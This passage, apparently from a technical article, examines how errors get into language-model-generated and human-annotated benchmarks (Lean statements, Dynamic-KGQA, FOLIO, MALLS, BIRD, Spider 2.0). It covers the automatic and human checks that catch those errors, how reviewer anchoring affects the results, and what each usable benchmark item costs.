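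Most of the 41 statements were faithful translations of false mathematics. One claims that for every well-behaved function *f* with *f*(0) ≠ 0, there is a constant *C* such that

|1 − Σₖ₌₀ᵐ f⁽ᵏ⁾(0)zᵏ / (k! f(0))| ≤ C|z|ᵐ⁺¹

for every *m* and every *z* with |*z*| ≤ 1. The numerical check found the counterexample *f*(*z*) = *e*ᶻ. With *m* = 1, the left side is |1 − (1 + *z*)| = |*z*|, so *C* would have to be at least 1/|*z*|. That grows without limit as *z* approaches 0, so no constant is large enough. Every other method accepted the statement, and a judge asked only whether the translation is faithful is right to do so.

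On RLM25, the mechanical checks found no defects that the semantic checks had missed. The numerical check flagged only 12 of the 621 statements, and four of those were false alarms that occurred because the program misinterpreted the project's definitions.

### Premises that cannot all be true

Only the vacuity check caught the faulty entry about Fresnel integrals, number 7.13.5 in the Digital Library. The source lists the zeros of one such integral in a quarter of the complex plane, in order of distance from the origin. The Lean version instead assumes that their real parts increase along the list, so the first zero would have the smallest real part. But the integral has zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so no list of all the zeros can meet this assumption.

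This case is weak evidence of how often the vacuity check succeeds, because Mei and Douglas developed the check in response to it. They also planted 20 statements with impossible assumptions. GPT-5.5 flagged all 20 and the vacuity check flagged none, presumably because those statements had no finished proofs to test. Planted contradictions may be easier for a language model to spot than accidental ones.

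*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes another accidental contradiction, in the combinatorics benchmark CombiBench. To say that *N* is the smallest period of a sequence, the Lean version required that no number below *N* be a period. But 0 is below *N*, and shifting a sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 always counts as a period. No sequence can meet the requirement, which makes the theorem trivial to prove.

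Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search for such contradictions and for counterexamples. The programs produced 4,833 findings on about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five benchmarks. Of these findings, 398 came with a formal certificate that the statement was unprovable or empty. Many of the others are only warnings, for example about a division without a condition that the divisor isn't zero. Lean defines 2/0 as 0, so a formula can be valid in Lean and still mean something unintended. The programs cannot check whether a statement matches the original problem, so the researchers used language models to look for mismatches and had people confirm the results.

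Only some of this applies to ordinary questions. The numerical check can expose a false source because a program can calculate both sides of an equation separately. But a query about who founded an academy returns only what the graph already contains, so a comparable test would need a second source.

Contradictions are easier to find in ordinary questions than in Lean. A database query with contradictory conditions returns nothing, and Z3 can check whether a logic puzzle's premises have a solution. The semantic checks should carry over best to these questions, but the error rates in the table come from mathematics and may not hold for questions about people and places.

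### A path in the graph and three judges

Combining the checks can still let many faulty items through. *Dynamic-KGQA* (Dammu, Naidu and Shah, 2025) presents a dataset of the same name, in which every item had to pass a check against a knowledge graph and be approved by three language models. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, only 27 of the 60 sampled items (45%) were correct. Their reviewers may have been strict, since Zhang and colleagues built the rival KGQAGen, but many of the examples are plainly faulty.

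The program takes a short text and looks up the text's entities in YAGO, a knowledge graph derived from Wikidata. It collects the triples around them, then cuts these down to roughly the smallest set that still connects the entities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes questions from the remaining triples, each with an answer and a *path*, the triples that lead to the answer. The path check confirms that every triple in the path is in the set that Claude received.

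Three smaller models then check whether the question is well formed, whether it gives away its answer or is trivial, whether the triples support the answer, and whether the answer fully addresses the question. The program discards an item if any of the three models finds a fault.

One accepted question asks which athlete from Novosibirsk shares a nationality with the owner of the United Shipbuilding Corporation. The only accepted answer is Yevgeni Andreyev, though other Russian athletes from the city fit just as well. Every triple in the path can be true without making Andreyev the only answer. If φ(*x*) means that *x* meets the conditions in the question and *a* is the answer, a sound path establishes

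φ(*a*)

while an answer key with a single name also requires

∀*x* (φ(*x*) → *x* = *a*)

where ∀*x* means "for every *x*". Triples about Andreyev can't show that nobody else qualifies. Cutting down the graph makes the problem worse, because it can remove the other athletes before Claude writes the question. Andreyev then looks like the only answer. The judges have no instruction to look for other answers, and they too assess the answer against the supporting triples.

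The path check doesn't even guarantee that the triples answer the question. Another item, which all three judges approved, asks which actor in *The Hospital* was born in the same country as Albert Einstein. The key is George C. Scott, but he was born in the United States and Einstein was born in Germany. The triples may have linked the two men through something other than birthplace, such as citizenship.

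Replacing Andreyev's name with a variable would turn his path into a query. Running it on all of YAGO would return every recorded athlete who fits. KGQAGen requires a query's results to match the answer key exactly, and that rule would reject this item.

### How much a second filter helps

The benefit of a second check depends on whether it catches the errors that get past the first. Suppose that a generator writes 1,000 items, of which 300 are faulty. Check A misses 30% of the faulty items and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones. Check B misses 20% and wrongly rejects 10%. If *m* is the share of faulty items that pass both checks, and the two reject sound items independently, then

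accepted-error rate = 0.3*m* / (0.3*m* + 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.90)

If the misses are also independent, *m* is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Even if they aren't, *m* can't be more than 0.2, because check B misses only 20% of faulty items.

| Filter | Faulty items accepted | Sound items accepted | Accepted-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check A alone | 90 | 665 | 11.9% |
| Check B alone | 60 | 630 | 8.7% |
| Both, with independent misses | 18 | 599 | 2.9% |
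| Both, if A also misses half of what B misses | 30 | 599 | 4.8% |
| Both, if A also misses everything B misses | 60 | 599 | 9.1% |

If the two checks miss errors independently, combining them cuts the error rate to a third of the rate with check B alone. If check A misses every error that B misses, the combination is slightly worse than B alone, because the only extra items A removes are sound. A weaker second check can do more harm. If B caught none of the errors that A missed, its miss rate would be at least 30% and the combined error rate would be 13.1%, which is worse than with A alone.

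In Beyond Compilation, the full combination of checks found 61 hidden defects, and the semantic checks missed 34 of them, so the mechanical checks added a lot. In Dynamic-KGQA, neither the path check nor the judges looked for other valid answers, so adding a fourth judge with the same instructions would probably have helped little.

### Testing a formula on concrete examples

A builder can have a model write examples instead of a verdict, so that the checks are less likely to miss the same errors. Raza and Milic-Frayling (2025) call their version *semantic self-verification* in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*. A language model translates a puzzle into code for the solver Z3. For each rule, it also writes one situation that the rule allows and one that it forbids. Z3 then tests whether the translated rule allows the first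 and forbids the second.

One of their puzzles, from the US law school admission test, concerns technicians who repair radios, televisions and video recorders. According to one rule, Stacy doesn't repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. If R(*x*, *m*) means that *x* repairs machines of type *m*, the correct formula is

∀*m* ¬(R(Stacy, *m*) ∧ R(Yolanda, *m*))

A model might write ∃*m*, "for some *m*", instead of ∀*m*. The formula would then require only at least one type that Stacy and Yolanda don't both repair. In the forbidden example, they both repair televisions. The faulty formula allows this as long as they don't both repair some other type, such as radios, so Z3 finds a solution where there should be none and the rule fails the test.

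When a rule fails on an example, the program shows that example to the model and prompts it for a correction. It also tries several separate translations and stops at the first one that passes every test. An answer counts as verified only if all the examples pass and the code meets some general conditions, such as giving a single answer.

These are the results with GPT-4, now an old model:

| Dataset | All answers correct | Answers verified | Verified answers that match the published key |
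|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT (law school test) | 71.3% | 21.7% | 94.0% |
| FOLIO | 80.9% | 25.0% | 98.0% |
| LogicalDeduction | 89.7% | 43.7% | 100% |
| PrOntoQA | 100% | 66.0% | 100% |
| ProofWriter | 98.0% | 75.2% | 98.7% |

Raza and Milic-Frayling found that the published key was wrong in all of the roughly ten cases where it differed from a verified answer. With the key corrected, every verified answer was right. This result is most informative for the law school puzzles, where nearly three in ten of all answers were wrong. But only about 50 of the puzzle answers were verified, and with no errors among 50, the true error rate for verified answers could still be as high as 6%. On PrOntoQA, every answer was right, verified or not, so verification couldn't improve on accepting them all.

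Combining the checks also rejects many good items. In a sample of answers that were not verified, 10% had a correct program and a wrong example. A builder who needs 1,000 hard puzzles might have to generate 4,000 or 5,000.

Two examples per rule are also too few to catch every mistake. In the kitchen puzzle, a model could illustrate "exactly one roommate cleans" with a forbidden case where nobody cleans. The mistranslation "at least one" also forbids that case, so it would pass the check. A case where Ben and Cai both clean would expose the error.

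With the weaker GPT-3.5, five wrong answers passed. In one case, the program used a single symbol for "nice" and "kind", and no example had someone who was only one of the two. In another, GPT-3.5 translated "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet" in both the rule and the example, so the two agreed. Two more passed because GPT-3.5 added rules that weren't in the puzzle.

The same idea could work for database queries. To test a query for Peace Prize *winners* who founded the International Volapük Academy, a builder could invent a small graph in which the founder received only a nomination. The query should return nothing. If it mistakenly looks for nominees, it would return the founder, so the test would reveal the error whatever the real graph contains.

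### Deriving the meaning without a language model

Raza and Milic-Frayling still rely on one language model for both the rules and the examples. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) makes the final decision without a language model. It uses the English Resource Grammar, a large set of rules handwritten by linguists, to work out what a sentence can mean. A program turns each possible reading into a formula, and Z3 checks whether the language model's formula is logically equivalent to any of them.

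If a sentence is ambiguous, like "Every student read a book", the program accepts a formula for any of its readings. It rejects a formula only if it has checked every reading and none is equivalent to the formula. If the search is incomplete or the sentence contains a construction that the program can't handle, it gives no verdict.

Clark and Katz used three established test sets of fairly simple sentences and a harder set they wrote themselves. When the program gave a verdict, it was nearly always right, and it did much better than LLM judges and back-translation. Back-translation can miss a systematic mistake because the model may repeat it in reverse. For example, a model that always confuses two relations may turn the right word into the wrong symbol and then turn that symbol back into the right word. The grammar doesn't depend on the language model, so there is no reason to expect it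 to make the same mistake.

The program would probably fail to reach a verdict more often on long or unusual questions. Clark and Katz mention a similar proposal for SPARQL queries, but it is preliminary and has not been evaluated.

A builder of test questions would also need a stricter rule. If an ambiguous sentence has two readings with different answers, a formula for either reading passes, but a person who chooses the other one is marked wrong. To catch this, a solver could work out the answer under each reading on the same list, and the builder could reject any question whose answers differ.

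### Adding exact rules to a neural fact-checker

Exact rules and a language model could also complement each other in checking numbers and units. Genpei Zhang (2026), in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, trained a small neural model to compare a sentence from a scientific paper with a summary and label the summary as correct or as containing one of four kinds of error. The model's average F1 score was 0.899 overall, where 1 is perfect. But it labelled only 36.5% of correct summaries as correct when they gave the same quantity in different units, such as 368.15 K instead of 95 °C.

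Averaging the model's predictions with those of a rule-based program brought no improvement, and neither did giving the program's findings to the model as extra input. Training the model on the program's labels made it much worse, because only 53% of those labels were right. The program could convert units exactly, but it often misread other parts of a sentence.

The conversion rules helped when Genpei Zhang used them only to write more training examples. Rewriting a correct summary in different units keeps it correct, so each new example has a reliable label. With about 155 such examples added to each training run, the share of converted quantities that the model recognised rose from 36.5% to 98.2%, and its overall score stayed about the same. On an outside test of 206 scientific claims, it got seven more right, too small a difference to show a general improvement.

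Zhang also tried a rule that used the shared label when the program and the model agreed and the model's label when they disagreed. That rule always gives the model's label, so it can't improve on the model. When the two disagree, a hybrid filter for test questions instead discards the item or sends it to a person.

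## What human reviewers find and where to send them

An item that the automatic checks can't settle may go to a person, but people overlook errors too. MALLS is a collection of about 28,000 English sentences paired with formulas in first-order logic, all written by GPT-4. Its developers set aside 1,000 pairs as a test set and said people had checked them. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, re-examined the first 100 of these and found 42 wrong formulas. Three had syntax errors, which a program can catch, and the other 39 were well-formed but had the wrong meaning.

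One sentence states that a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities. GPT-4's formula has the implication backwards:

∀x (Vacation(x) ∧ Relaxing(x) → BeautifulScenery(x) ∧ EnjoyableActivities(x))

According to this formula, every relaxing vacation has both features, but a vacation with both features need not be relaxing. A hurried reviewer could miss the mistake because the formula contains all the right words.

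The first 100 pairs are not a random sample, but if they are typical, between 33% and 52% of the formulas in the test set are wrong.

### Two logic datasets, re-examined

Brunello and colleagues also went through the validation set of FOLIO, a benchmark of reasoning problems. Each problem has a short story, a conclusion and a label marking the conclusion as true, false or uncertain. The stories and conclusions come with formulas, and the researchers counted each story and each conclusion as one item.

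| | MALLS | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|
| Items re-examined | 100 | 275 |
| Wrong formula | 42 (42%) | 117 (42.5%) |
| – because of a syntax error | 3 | 29 |
| – because of a wrong meaning | 39 | 88 |
| Ambiguous wording | 51 (51%) | 49 (17.8%) |
| Ambiguous wording and wrong formula | 19 | 37 |

The two error rates look the same but aren't directly comparable, because a MALLS item is one sentence, while a FOLIO story has about six and counts as wrong if any of them is wrong. The 73 stories and 202 conclusions contain about 640 sentences. If each faulty item had just one wrong sentence, 18% of FOLIO's sentences would be wrong, less than half the rate in MALLS.

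FOLIO's labels were more accurate than its formulas. The reviewers corrected the labels of 17 of the 202 conclusions (8.4%). When they ran the original formulas through the solver Z3, the result differed from the published label 18% of the time, mostly because of errors in the formulas. Many faulty formulas must therefore have led to the right label, just as a query with a missing condition can still return the right person.

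The reviewers called a sentence ambiguous if a careful reader could defend two formulas that are not equivalent. For example, the rule that an organization is non-profit "if it has a charitable mission" and meets two other conditions could be a definition, or it could allow for non-profits that don't meet all three conditions. Few readers would find such a sentence confusing, but the dataset stores only one formula, so a model that uses the other reading is marked wrong.

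A doctoral student and a research fellow, both trained in logic, each reviewed half of the items and then cross-checked the other's half. They disagreed about whether the original formula was correct for 9.1% of the FOLIO items and 7% of the MALLS items, and about ambiguity for 10.2% and 13%, respectively. They might have disagreed more often if neither had seen the other's verdicts. They settled every disagreement by discussion.

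Correcting the formulas made three language models look much better at translating sentences into logic:

| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 52.1% | 68.0% |

On FOLIO, the scores rose by 11 to 23 points, and Gemma's lead over GPT-4o mini grew from 2.5 points to 12.7. Wrong answer keys usually lower the most accurate model's score the most, as the formula for measured accuracy implies. But the models also received a corrected list of the symbols to use, so part of the rise may come from better instructions rather than better keys.

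Gemma scored 66% on the original MALLS formulas, but only 58 of the 100 were right, so it must have matched at least eight wrong ones. It may have made the same mistakes as GPT-4, or the original list of symbols may have led it to the faulty formulas.

### Reviewing the doubtful items first

Re-examining 375 items by hand is feasible, but re-examining 28,000 is much harder. Brunello and colleagues therefore tested a form of *directed review*, in which a language model's answers determine which items people review first. The model receives a sentence, its formula and the meanings of the symbols. It answers "yes" if the formula is correct, "no" if it is wrong and "?" if the sentence is ambiguous or the model is unsure. If it answers "no" or "?", it also writes a new formula, which replaces the old one. People first review any output that the program can't read, then the items marked "?", then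 "no" and finally "yes".

This order puts the least reliable formulas first. Across three models and three datasets, the formula that remained after this step was correct for 93% of the items marked "yes", 51% of those marked "no" and 28% of those marked "?".

The researchers then simulated a reviewer who corrects every item perfectly, and calculated what share of the items this reviewer would have to see before 90% of the formulas were right. These are the results with Gemma:

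| Starting point and order of review | MALLS | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|
| Original formulas, random order | 76% | 76% |
| Gemma's own translations, random order | 29% | 61% |
| Gemma's own translations, judged and revised by Gemma, doubtful items first (best setting) | 9% | 23% |
| Original formulas, judged and revised by Gemma, doubtful items first | 5% | 20% |

The first two rows follow from simple arithmetic. If a share *A* of the formulas is right at the start and the reviewer picks items at random, the share to review is

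(0.90 − *A*) / (1 − *A*)

For FOLIO's original formulas, *A* is 0.575 and the result is 76%. Using Gemma's translations instead, which are right 74.2% of the time, lowers the result to 61% before any gain from the order of review. On MALLS, where Gemma translates 86% of the sentences correctly, using its translations is enough to save most of the work.

So the reviewer accounts for only part of the improvement in accuracy. Reviewing a given share of the items can raise accuracy by at most that share, even if every reviewed item was wrong. On MALLS, reviewing 5% of the items was enough to reach 90% accuracy, so at least 85% of the formulas must have been right before review, compared with 58% in the original. Gemma's rewrites therefore accounted for at least 27 of the 32 points gained. On FOLIO, the reviewer could have added at most 20 of the 32.5 points gained, so the rewrites accounted for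 at least 12.5.

A real reviewer would do worse than the simulated one, because people make mistakes and a plausible rewrite on the screen can mislead them. The amount of review needed also depends on the model. With GPT-4o mini in its best setting, the simulated reviewer had to see 46% of FOLIO to reach the same accuracy.

Telling Gemma to be suspicious made the results worse. Some prompts told it to assume the formula was wrong until it had failed to find a flaw, or to answer "?" whenever it had any doubt. These prompts probably sent too many good formulas to the front of the queue. Reviewing the longest sentences or formulas first, which needs no verdicts, was also much less effective.

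Rewriting can also damage good data. Brunello and colleagues ran the method on 213 logic-course translations that instructors had already validated with an automatic tool. The models made unnecessary changes that introduced errors into up to 5% of them. Accepting the rewrites without review could therefore lower the accuracy of a dataset that is already 97% correct.

### Queries that run but answer a different question

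In a text-to-SQL benchmark, a model turns a question about a database into an SQL query. A program runs this query and the benchmark's own query, which serves as the answer key, and the model gets the point if the results match. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) audited two of the best-known text-to-SQL benchmarks. They found errors in 263 of the 498 items in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow items with public queries (62.8%).

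They sorted the errors into four patterns. An item can have more than one.

| Pattern | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't fit the wording of the question | 77 | 37 | The question excludes the end points of a range, but the query includes them |
| The query misreads the database | 152 | 44 | A question about schools also counts school districts |
| The item gets a fact about the subject wrong | 28 | 9 | "Grades 1 through 12" includes kindergarten |
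| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 | Two tables have a column for a doctor's diagnosis |

A query with any of these faults can run normally. One question in Spider 2.0-Snow asks for the weather within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. The database function takes the longitude first, but the annotators put the latitude first, so the query searches for weather in north-western Ukraine.

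The most common problem in both benchmarks was that annotators misread the database. A reviewer has to look at the data to find such an error, because the question and the query may seem to agree. In BIRD, a column that separates schools from districts was labeled "unuseful", which led annotators to ignore it.

Jin and Zhu built an AI agent for this work, *SAR-Agent*, based on OpenAI's o3. The agent writes a small query to test one aspect of an item, runs it, looks at the result and decides what to test next, with a limit of 30 rounds. One BIRD question asks what percentage of the playing cards without a power value are in French. The agent proceeded as follows:

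1. It counted the cards without a power value and found 31,053.
2. It joined them to the table of translations, as the benchmark's query does, and got 128,569 rows, because a card can have a row for each of several languages.
3. It counted the cards that have a French translation and found 14,892.
4. It ran the benchmark's query, which returned about 13%.
5. It divided 14,892 by 31,053 and got 48%.

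The benchmark's query divided by the number of translations instead of the number of cards. The agent could see this error in the numbers, but a judge that only reads the query has to notice it in the code.

Two of the researchers independently examined every item the agent had flagged, and all four discussed any disagreements. They counted a flag as correct if at least one of the agent's reasons was valid. They confirmed 228 of 274 flagged items in BIRD Mini-Dev, a precision of 83%, and 70 of 79 in Spider 2.0-Snow, or 89%. The researchers then looked for similar errors in other questions about the same databases, and added the errors from an earlier audit of BIRD by SQL experts at Arcwise. The agent had found 138 of the 161 items that Arcwise had identified as faulty.

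The true error rates may be even higher, since nobody independently reviewed the items that the agent had passed. However, some objections are strict. For example, BIRD's notes calculate a patient's age by subtracting the birth year from the current year, and Jin and Zhu count this as an error because it ignores the birthday.

Both benchmarks had already gone through human review. Two annotators worked separately on each BIRD item before an expert reviewed it. The Spider 2.0 team corrected 45% of its items in a first round of validation and 5% in a second. The drop could mean that few errors were left, or that reviewers kept overlooking the same kinds of errors.

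Corrections can also introduce errors. In July 2025, the Spider 2.0 team rewrote the questions in 71 of the 121 items to make them clearer. According to Jin and Zhu, this reduced the error rate only from 66.1% to 62.8% and added new errors to six items. One of the six now asks for a percentage of motorcyclist deaths, calculated by dividing deaths by collisions. That figure can exceed 100% because one collision can kill more than one rider.

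### Scores and ranks after correction

To measure the effect on a leaderboard, Jin and Zhu drew 100 random items from BIRD's development set and found that 48 needed correction. They then ran 16 text-to-SQL systems on the original and corrected versions. The full correction changed queries, questions, background notes and sometimes the database. In a separate test, people corrected only the queries. The table shows seven of the systems, with their ranks in brackets.

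| System | Original items | Only queries corrected | Fully corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73% (1) | 69% (13) | 71% (7) |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% (2) | 71% (7) | 69% (11) |
| GSR | 66% (4) | 75% (3) | 68% (13) |
| GenaSQL | 64% (6) | 75% (3) | 81% (1) |
| CHESS | 62% (7) | 80% (1) | 81% (1) |
| MAC-SQL | 58% (14) | 70% (10) | 75% (5) |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56% (15) | 58% (15) | 52% (16) |

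After the full correction, scores changed by −7% to +31% relative to the original, and systems moved up or down by as many as nine places. The rank correlation between the original and corrected results was only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order. The original sample had ranked the systems in roughly the same order as the whole development set, with a correlation of 0.85, so the choice of questions for the sample is not the main explanation for the reordering.

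Some of these moves in rank reflect small differences in score. In the last column, two points separate eighth place from 13th, and each point is one question. Wrong queries explain little of GSR's fall of nine places. It ranked third when people corrected only the queries, and dropped to 13th only after the other changes.

CHESS's rise is much better evidence that wrong keys distorted the leaderboard, because it gained 18 points from the corrected queries alone. CHESS went from wrong to right on 12 of the items where the full correction changed only the query. On 11 of these, the query CHESS had written for the original item already agreed with the correction. Five of the 12 errors occurred because the annotators had left out DISTINCT, the SQL keyword that stops a query from counting the same thing more than once.

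On two of those five items, SFT CodeS-15B's answer went from being marked right to being marked wrong, because it had left out DISTINCT, the same mistake the annotators had made in the original benchmark.

Even when the answer key is correct, a wrong query can be marked right if the database is too small for the two to give different results. One BIRD question asks which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, and in alphabetical order a lap of 11 minutes comes before one of two minutes. The original data had no lap long enough to be misplaced this way, so a query that sorted the text returned the right driver. Jin and Zhu added an 11-minute lap, which makes that query fail. They changed the database in this way for six items.

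### Judging an item before reading the model's report

Reviewers who start from a model's report may check only the parts of an item that it flags. If it flags nothing, they may pass the item after a quick glance, and if it includes a correction, they may accept that correction without considering others. Psychologists call this tendency to rely on the first suggestion *anchoring*.

Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, designed a correction process that limits it. They applied it to about 2,500 random items from BIRD's training set, in five stages:

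1. A model reviewer based on o3 investigates the item and writes a report, with a suggested correction if it finds an error.
2. An expert goes through a checklist and judges the item *before* opening the report. The expert then reads the report and drafts a correction.
3. A second expert investigates the item and the draft with the same checklist. If the two disagree, a third expert revises the correction.
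4. If the disagreement continues, three experts meet to settle it. They drop the item if nobody can repair it, usually because the database doesn't contain the answer.
5. A program checks that the corrected query returns a result, and that this result differs from the old one. Items that fail go back to the experts.

The checklist covers mistakes that reviewers tend to overlook, such as queries that mishandle ties or missing values. For "Name the movies with the most ratings", the original query returned one film even if several tied for the most. For a question about the range of basketball players' body mass index, the query included players whose height or weight the database records as 0. Other mistakes could be found just by reading carefully. For example, one question was about tweets with over 1,000 likes, but its query looked for more than ten.

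The experts found at least one error in 61.1% of the items. They corrected the query in 52.1%, the question in 26.2% and the background notes in 18.2%.

When the model reviewer reported an error, it was right 90.6% of the time. But it found only 24.5% of the errors, so experts who relied on its reports alone would have missed the rest.

These figures also indicate how little a clean report was worth. Let *e* be the share of faulty items, *r* the share of these that the reviewer flags and *p* the precision of its flags. The share of faulty items among those that it passes is

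*e*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *er*/*p*)

If the published rates apply to whole items, *e* = 0.611, *r* = 0.245 and *p* = 0.906, so 55% of the items that the model reviewer passed would have been faulty. By contrast, fewer than 3% of the FOLIO and MALLS formulas that Gemma marked "yes" were wrong. Directed review saves work only if almost none of the items that people skip are faulty, and high precision doesn't guarantee that.

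A builder can find out by having a random sample of the approved items reviewed by people who haven't seen the model's verdicts. At a rate like BIRD's, about 55 of 100 sampled items would be faulty. Brunello and colleagues likewise recommend trying their method on a small calibration set before using it with a new model or dataset.

The low recall is hard to reconcile with the audit of BIRD Mini-Dev, which used a similar reviewer. The 228 confirmed items make up 46% of that set, so even if every item was faulty, the agent must have found at least 46% of the faulty items. Zhu and Choi may have found subtler errors with their checklist, or they may have counted individual errors instead of items. The earlier audit may also have missed many errors because people concentrated on what the agent had flagged.

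Nobody has compared the two orders of reading on the same items, so the size of the anchoring effect is unknown. The process doesn't entirely remove anchoring, since the second expert sees the first one's draft. Even so, 16.2% of the first-round corrections failed this second examination because they were unsound or incomplete. Some items needed four rounds, and only five led to a conflict that required a meeting.

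Models trained on wrong queries can also learn the annotators' habits. In one of Zhu and Choi's experiments, a model trained on the uncorrected items used DISTINCT correctly in only five of 30 problems that required it.

### Faster descriptions of existing queries

Companies often have thousands of old SQL queries but no record of the questions they were written to answer. *BenchPress* (Wenz, Bouattour and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that turns such queries into benchmark items. For each query, the tool finds the relevant tables and similar queries that people have already described. A language model then suggests four descriptions, and a person picks one, edits it or asks for new ones. The tool splits nested queries into simpler parts and describes each part before combining the results.

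In a study with 18 participants, one group used BenchPress, another used an ordinary chatbot and the third used no language model. Everyone described the same 30 queries, some from BIRD and the others from Beaver, a harder benchmark based on real organisations' databases. Wenz and colleagues then checked by hand whether each description covered the important parts of the query.

| | BenchPress | Ordinary chatbot | No language model |
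|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Beaver | 86.1% | 66.2% | 60.1% |
| Accuracy on BIRD | 100% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Average time for all 30 queries | 28 minutes | 32 minutes | 184 minutes |

Both kinds of assistance made the work about six times as fast, so most of the time saved came from the language model itself. BenchPress's own features improved accuracy on Beaver, where column names are obscure and some terms make sense only to insiders. Each group had only about six people, so the exact differences are uncertain.

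The researchers also tested the descriptions by translating them back into SQL. BenchPress's descriptions led to the largest share of fully correct reconstructions. The other two groups' descriptions more often lost details such as the order of the rows.

A query can be wrong even when its description is accurate. Participants working with a language model described the BIRD queries perfectly, yet about half of BIRD's items contain errors. Writing the question from the query should prevent mismatches, but if the query counts translations instead of cards, an accurate question will also ask about translations. The question and query will then match, but perhaps nobody would want to ask that question.

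### How clean a reviewed benchmark can be

Questions written by people need not have high error rates. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) presents 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten facts from Wikipedia tables. One of 44 annotators wrote each question and its answer, and a second person checked them. Only 39% of the drafts passed without comment. The annotators corrected 51%, mostly for typing errors and vague wording, and discarded 10%. At least one more person verified each correction.

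An audit of 481 finished items found eight errors, a rate of 1.7%, with an estimated range of 0.8% to 3.2% for the full set. Most of the errors were ambiguous questions, not false answers. The rate is lower than the 3.7% for KGQAGen's model-written items, but the margins of error overlap.

ListQA's questions are also easier to check than SQL queries. A reviewer can compare the answer with a single table, and most questions specify a period, so the answers shouldn't go out of date. But completeness was judged only against that table. If the table omits an award that an actor received, the answer key omits it too, and a model that names the award loses credit. The audit would not have counted the omission as an error.

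*AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 3,920 programming problems that a language model wrote without human help. The model starts from real code and writes a working solution and test inputs. A program runs the solution on these inputs and records the outputs as the expected answers. The model then writes the text of the problem, and a second model checks whether the tests fit the text.

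Human reviewers judged 87.6% of the problems valid. The expected outputs match the solution that produced them, but Chou and colleagues found that the model often left necessary information out of the problem text. For example, it might omit the name of the function that the tests call, so a programmer who chooses another name fails every test.

Between them, the tested models solved 74.8% of the problems, leaving 25.2% unsolved. If all the invalid problems were among the unsolved ones, they would make up about half of that group. Reviewers with limited time could start there, although a model may also have "solved" a problem with a faulty test by making the same mistake as the test.

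## What a usable question costs

Published prices for generated benchmarks usually cover only the model calls and leave out the people who check the results. A fuller measure is the *cost per usable item*, which is everything spent on generation, checking and review, divided by the number of accepted items that are correct. If *e* is the accepted-error rate, then

cost per usable item = (generation + checking + review) / (accepted items × (1 − *e*))

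The price of a single model call is a poor guide to the cost of a usable question. The total includes the drafts that a filter rejects, which may be most of them. Each surviving item may then need ten more calls to check it, followed by several minutes of a person's time.

### Where the money went in FinInteract

*FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) breaks down its costs by stage. The benchmark tests whether a model detects that a financial question is ambiguous. For example, "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" has two defensible answers for 2023: $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for the segment that contains its apps. Each item stores both answers and a hidden note specifying which one the user means. The model can ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions to find out.

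To create an item, GPT-5 reads a passage from a company's filings and either drafts the whole item or reports that the passage contains no suitable ambiguity. A program then checks the draft against 14 simple rules without calling a model. For example, the hidden note must not contain the answer. Finally, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini each try five times to answer the question without the note. If at least two of the ten attempts reach the intended reading and its answer, the program rejects the item as too easy to guess.

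Only 11.5% of 1,127 candidate passages led to a draft, but 98.5% of the drafts passed the ten attempts. A passage that failed at the writing stage cost $0.020, and one that went through the whole pipeline cost $0.155. The average cost per candidate passage was therefore

0.885 × $0.020 + 0.115 × $0.155 ≈ $0.035

Since the pipeline accepted only 11.3% of the candidates, each accepted item cost about $0.31, some 15 times as much as one failed writing call. If a successful writing call costs the same as a failed one, the $0.31 divides up like this:

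| Spending per accepted item | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| About eight writing calls on passages that failed | $0.16 | 50% |
| One successful writing call | $0.02 | 6% |
| Ten attempts to answer, with grading | $0.14 | 44% |

By Wang and colleagues' own figures, failed passages are the largest expense but only about half of the total, although the researchers write that these passages dominate the cost. Choosing better passages would help less than the low success rate suggests. If twice as many passages led to a draft, the cost per accepted item would fall only to about $0.23, because every draft would still need its ten attempts. These amounts are rough because the unit costs come from test runs with 20 passages for the writing stage and six for the full pipeline.

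The ten attempts also don't check whether the answer key is right. A wrong key makes an item more likely to pass, because the models are unlikely to give the same wrong answer. To check the keys, two finance professionals reviewed 60 items and rejected one, which gives an error rate of 1.7%, with a plausible range from 0.3% to 9%. The rejected item was about a company's revenue, and neither of its two answers included total revenue, the obvious answer. Most of the benchmark's nine items about how companies recognise revenue have the same fault, so at least five of the 173 items are doubtful.

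An error rate of 1.7% raises the cost per usable item only from $0.31 to $0.32. Human labour matters far more, and the $0.31 excludes human spot checks of 10–20% of the accepted items. Wang and colleagues paid their annotators $50 an hour. If one annotator spent five minutes on each checked item, the spot checks would add between $0.42 and $0.83 per accepted item, more than the model calls cost per item. The model calls for the entire benchmark cost about $54, roughly what one annotator earned in an hour.

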